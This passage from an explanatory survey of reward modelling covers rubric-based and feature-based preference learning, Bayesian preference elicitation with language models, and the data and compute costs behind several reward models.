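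A rubric can work without any preference labels if its author also sets the weights, but the weights then express the author's priorities and haven't been checked against other people's choices. The stronger version of LMUnit, which uses rubrics, scored 82.1 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. It beat every earlier reward model that Liu and colleagues compared, but the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 84.1 with no rubrics and about a ninth as many parameters. Both approaches evidently work well, though Skywork-Reward-V2 depended on 26 million preference comparisons.

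Named qualities can also help to preserve variety. A chatbot that repeatedly generates answers and learns from judgements of them tends to drift towards whatever quality most people favour. Kim, Yoon and colleagues tried to prevent this in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) with a list of 25 qualities in five groups: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. The style group contains clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency.

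GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, guessed which quality in each group had led to the choice in each of 10,000 labelled comparisons. Classifiers then learned to predict the relevant qualities from the question alone. For new questions, the system adjusts these predictions so that each quality comes up as often as it did in the original labels. If conciseness explained 30% of the original choices within its group, it is the style target for 30% of the new questions. A language model then turns the assigned qualities into instructions for the chatbot.

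The trained model reportedly drifted less towards particular qualities, and its answers grew less in length, although the method wasn't designed to limit length. On a chatbot benchmark that corrects for length, the win rate improved by 7.7% over the starting model, 2.1% more than with a standard method that used the same new questions. However, nobody asked the original raters why they had chosen as they did. If GPT-4o tends to explain choices by clarity when the real reason was length, the system will preserve the wrong distribution. The list also forces every choice to have exactly one reason in each group, even when a group had nothing to do with the choice.

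### Letting a language model suggest what to ask

All these lists describe what people in general might want. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, used a language model to propose a starting list of features for learning one person's preferences in a domain. A Bayesian learner keeps a distribution over the person's weights on those features and selects the comparison with the highest expected information, as in the robotics studies. The language model then puts that comparison into ordinary words.

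A language model can suggest sensible features for almost any topic, but it does not reliably track its uncertainty about each feature's weight. Once it has features, a Bayesian learner can track this uncertainty and work out which question would reduce it most. In Handa and colleagues' user studies, combining the two did better than using either alone.

The list can still be incomplete. A language model asked about car journeys would probably list speed, cost and comfort, and might omit carsickness. The learner would then become confident in the wrong weights, just as it would with a designer's incomplete list. But adding a feature takes much less work than it used to. If the passenger mentions that hard acceleration makes her ill, a sentence describing the new feature may be enough for a language model to start scoring it.

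### Who paid for the missing labels?

Pretraining arguably just shifts the need for data and compute to an earlier stage. POLAR's larger model took 912 specialised processors 175 hours to pretrain, or about 160,000 processor-hours. It started from a language model already trained on 4 trillion tokens of text, and the 184 models and checkpoints in POLAR's pool had to generate most of another 3.6 trillion. The forum votes behind WorldPM are also human judgements, though nobody paid for them.

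Using named qualities also means rating every answer separately on each one. Scoring both answers in 10,000 comparisons on ten qualities takes 200,000 ratings, and each new answer needs ten more, whereas a single-score reward model processes each answer once.

The usual reply is that a developer pays for pretraining once and can then reuse the features for many tasks. The results with 7,000 labels support this, since the same forum training improved models fine-tuned on three different datasets. This is a good argument for a company that already has a language model, but a research group that needs a reward for one robot arm would spend far less on four designed features, unless it can reuse a suitable existing network.

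Reuse across tasks also doesn't guarantee that each new user will need to provide less data. Most of these reward models learn a standard that many raters share, and even then, going from 7,000 labels to 800,000 raised accuracy on people's chatbot votes by only 3.4 percentage points. A developer can avoid training a reward model by asking a language model which answer is better. Used this way, GPT-4o averaged 70.4 on the seven benchmarks, close to the best open reward models of its time. But Barreto and colleagues found that GPT-4o could not work out an individual's taste from ten labels, and that fitting personal weights to shared features worked much better.
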